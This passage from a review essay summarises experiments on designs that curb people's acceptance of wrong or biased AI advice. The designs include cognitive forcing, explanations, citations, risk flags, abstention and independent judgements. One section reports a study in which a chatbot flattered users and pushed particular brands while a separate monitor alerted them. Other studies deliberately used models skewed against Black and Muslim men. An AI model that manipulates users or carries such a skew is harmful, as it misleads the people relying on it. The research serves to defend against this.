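The second design halves the acceptance of wrong advice, yet users become less accurate. In this example, correct advice contradicts users in 24% of cases, while wrong advice contradicts them in only 14%. To keep accuracy the same, a design must therefore lower the acceptance rate for wrong advice by 1.7 percentage points for every point it lowers the rate for correct advice.

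When the AI gives the same wrong answer in every case of a certain type, the false-alarm rate equals the transfer rate, because both measure the share of users who switch to that answer among those who would not have made the error alone. The second design would halve the transfer of such an error but lower accuracy by 2 points, which an institution might accept. But an average false-alarm rate can be misleading here, because people may accept plausible, systematic errors more often than obvious ones.

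### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty conclusion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

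The experiment had three forcing designs. In one, participants answered before seeing the advice and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, and some also saw how confident the AI was.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
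|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the correct answers lost to wrong advice. But it did not significantly change accuracy across all meals, which suggests that participants made less use of the AI when it was right. Judging from the averages, accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, almost cancelling the gain where it was wrong. Forcing therefore reduced the acceptance of wrong advice more than the use of right advice, but the difference was too small to detectably improve overall accuracy.

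The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. If answering first generally has this effect, most judge-advisor experiments understate how much people adopt from tools that show advice immediately.

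Answering first also can't remove a skew that people have already learned, such as the drift in first answers that Glickman and Sharot found.

Forcing makes a system less pleasant to use, though the measured effect was modest. Participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs, but did not trust the forcing designs significantly less. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by customer ratings could pick one that protects users less from bad advice. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate the extra effort, but consumers to abandon systems that demand it.

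Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing improved the full decision about both ingredients more for people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, than for the rest. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on that decision rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6%, not a significant change, in the other. Accuracy on which ingredient to replace rose about equally, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the other. In an experiment on loan decisions, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait.

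Later experiments had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) notes that showing the complete solution worked better still. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and points to "alert fatigue" in doctors who see too many prompts.

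The most relevant test for a skewed advisor is an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise. In it, 373 people received biased AI recommendations while judging the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

One possible reason is that thinking harder helps only if it reveals something wrong. In an ambiguous case, a user who knows the machine is usually right can reason carefully and still defer to it. This may apply to people judging a stranger's risk of violence from a short description, whereas people in the food task could look at the plate again.

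### Alerts during a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested cognitive forcing by having 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, promoted particular brands or used other manipulative tactics. A separate program monitored the conversation, and in some groups an animated dog alerted the user when the program detected one of these tactics.

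Without alerts, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations that involved a manipulative tactic. Alerting them when a tactic was detected reduced this to 53.7%. When users also had to write a response, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. The groups had about 30 people each, too few to establish that writing a response did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand had no significant effect either.

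The alerts worked even though 80% of participants never flagged manipulation when given a way to do so. This fits Williams-Ceci's suggestion, from a study of skewed autocomplete, that a warning may have to appear alongside the text it concerns. But the compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so we can't tell from them whether the alerts also made people reject good ones. An institution would also need a monitor that can recognise the skew. A program can detect praise for a brand in a single message, but someone would have to compare many conversations to find a $3,000 difference between the salaries suggested to men and women.

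### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations could help users spot flaws in an AI's reasoning, but Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat an explanation as a general sign of competence without evaluating what it says. In their experiment's baseline condition, where the advice came with explanations, people followed wrong advice 64% of the time. Heat maps also had mixed results among clinicians, helping radiologists more than general hospital staff.

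Explanations seem to help when they make it easier to check an answer than to work one out. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with simulated AI advice. According to the summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is quicker than finding a way through a large maze.

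In the earlier calculation, a 4-minute check was worthwhile only if the machine erred more than once in 12 answers. An explanation that cuts the check to 1 minute lowers that threshold to one in 48. A user who estimates the error rate by Laplace's rule would then keep checking through 46 correct answers instead of ten. An explanation that takes as long to evaluate as the original problem does not change the threshold, and may lower the user's estimate of the error rate by sounding competent.

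Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement from explanations when they reanalysed data that included 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people who received explained advice in 16 experimental conditions. Discrimination did not consistently rise, and expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with advice alone.

Sources are more promising, because they give the user something to check. Blanchard and colleagues report that citations and noticeable inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. But *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time, so some of the benefit may have come from how trustworthy the sources looked.

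In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 participants each assessed eight factual claims and decided whether to use an AI's verdict or call for more research. They could see the evidence with one click, and they named it as their most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong. People who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the evidence. Participants consulted it less when the AI also gave a written explanation, so a designer who wants users to check might show the evidence before the explanation, though the experiment didn't test that order.

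Showing sources may protect users less against a political slant than against factual errors. If an assistant cites five accurate articles that support one side and none that support the other, a user who checks every citation will find no errors.

### Wording advice as a description

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested how the wording of biased advice affects how much of the bias people adopt. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers asked them to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and varied his race and religion at random.

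Participants without AI advice showed no significant bias. Others received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to recommend calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men, or from one without that bias. Some received the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", and others as a description, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

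When the skewed model gave instructions, the odds that clinicians called the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for others. Among non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 for race and 1.72 for religion. If clinicians had called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of Black men. When the same model only flagged a risk, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity. The published confidence intervals imply that the flags clearly reduced the disparity by religion, but the reduction by race could be due to chance among both clinicians and non-experts.

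The next table shows whether the flags also reduced the influence of good advice. It gives the odds of calling the police when the model advised it, divided by the odds when it didn't, so 1 means the advice had no influence.

| Participants | Model | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Unskewed | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians | Skewed | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | Unskewed | 2.87 | 1.18 |
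| Non-experts | Skewed | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Flags had no detectable influence on non-experts, whichever model produced them, so they removed the skew by removing the effect of the advice. Clinicians still followed the unskewed model's flags to some extent but not the skewed model's, which is what a good design should achieve. However, this difference is only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05, calculated from the published intervals). Adam and colleagues suggest that the skewed model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, flags might not protect against a model that shifted some police recommendations from white to Black men without raising the total.

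Besides their wording, the two versions differed in when they showed a message. Participants who received instructions always saw a recommendation, while those in the flag version had to infer from the absence of a flag that the model favoured medical help. People can easily overlook a missing message, which could explain part of the flags' weaker influence. The results still suggest that a tool should describe the risk it estimates and leave the action to the user, at least where users can judge the case well without help.

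### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of presenting a language model's advice. One added a disclaimer about relying on the model, one highlighted uncertain parts of its response, and one only implied the answer, so that the user had to work it out. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities from images. They gave an answer, received advice and answered again.

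With these changes, people relied less on wrong advice, but appropriate reliance generally did not improve, so they also benefited less from right advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice. The implied answer is a form of cognitive forcing, and its result was similar to the small net gain in the food experiment.

Highlighting uncertainty also works only if the model reports low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. A model trained on skewed hiring decisions may recommend men with high confidence because the training data consistently favoured them. Highlighting would then direct users' attention to the model's random errors and away from its systematic ones.

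### Advisors that sometimes withhold advice

An AI system can also abstain from giving advice that is unlikely to help. If the machine in the earlier example abstained on the 20 ambiguous cases, where it did no better than chance, its skew would disappear and users would lose no useful advice. But to do this, the machine would have to identify the cases in which it was skewed.

Withholding some advice could also change how people respond to the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. One group received advice every time. The other read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and saw "No advice available" for two of the decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the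 last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

| Participants' view of their own financial skill | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between self-rated experts and less confident participants, although the small decline among the less confident could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to the lower mental burden of having fewer recommendations to compare with their own judgement.

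The AI abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so the experiment shows only how abstention affects the acceptance of sound advice. Accepting the advice did not always improve an answer, because each question had two good options, and if someone had already picked one, the AI recommended the other. With a skewed advisor, the increase in acceptance could do harm. If self-rated experts also accepted wrong advice 15 percentage points more often, their transfer rate would rise by about 0.15.

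### Collecting judgements separately

Berger and colleagues propose a design in which people never see the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing any advice.

The researchers tested this rule on 41,809 existing decisions by 1,229 people, from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every pair of people who had judged it unaided. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than people who were shown the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

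The main drawback is that the rule required a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Accuracy also depended on who that person was. Compared with giving an average performer AI advice, adding a low performer as tiebreaker was 3.3 points less accurate, while adding a high performer was 9.7 points more accurate. An organisation could therefore keep its best people for the disputed cases.

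This design improves accuracy but does not filter out the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the design was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice. In disagreements, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong. People deciding whether to accept advice sided with it 34% and 20% of the time. In the model, the tiebreaker was therefore only slightly better at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones (discrimination of 0.48, compared with 0.43). Accuracy improves because the design adopts the AI's answer more often, and the AI was right 77% of the time.

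For a skew, the result depends on how well people judge the affected cases without help. If the AI is wrong in every such case, its answer is accepted only when the tiebreaker makes the same error, so the transfer rate equals the tiebreaker's error rate. In Vicente and Matute's tissue task, people working alone misclassified about 6% of the targeted samples, so separate judgements would give a transfer rate of about 0.06, compared with about 0.3 when people saw the labels. But in the breast-screening experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers without AI wrongly called back 79% of the healthy patients whom the AI had marked, so a tiebreaker would usually have agreed with the AI.

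With numerical estimates, combining the judgements always leaves some of the skew in the total. Suppose the correct score is 50, a reviewer working alone would give 50, and the machine gives 60:

- the reviewer sees the machine's score and moves 0.4 of the way: 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 54
- the reviewer does not see it, and a program averages the two scores: (50 + 60) ÷ 2 = 55

The machine's skew doesn't affect the second reviewer's judgement, but the final score is worse. Giving the machine less weight would reduce the skew, as it would if a reviewer discounted the machine's advice, but would also discard some useful information. Separate scores let an institution see that the machine averages 10 points more than its reviewers, compare both with known outcomes and subtract the error. It can't do this if reviewers have already blended the machine's scores into their own. Reviewers who never see the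 machine's output also can't adopt its skew.

### Tests on a skew and on scattered errors

Both Adam and colleagues and Vejandla and colleagues tested their designs on deliberately skewed advice, and the chatbot in *AI Watchdog* pushed users towards chosen recommendations. Most of the other evidence involves errors with no planted pattern, such as the unrecognised ingredients in the food task and the wrong answers in Berger and colleagues' datasets. The abstention experiment included no wrong advice.

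Designs that work on scattered errors may work less well on systematic ones. People can look at a meal and see that the system missed a bowl of rice, but a recommendation that follows a stereotype can look reasonable in each case. Cognitive forcing reduced the acceptance of wrong advice in the food task but not in the psychiatric one, although the experiments differed in too many ways to show that the kind of error was responsible. A direct test would give people the same number of wrong recommendations in two versions, scattered in one and concentrated on one group in the other, and measure how a design changes the acceptance of right and wrong advice in each.
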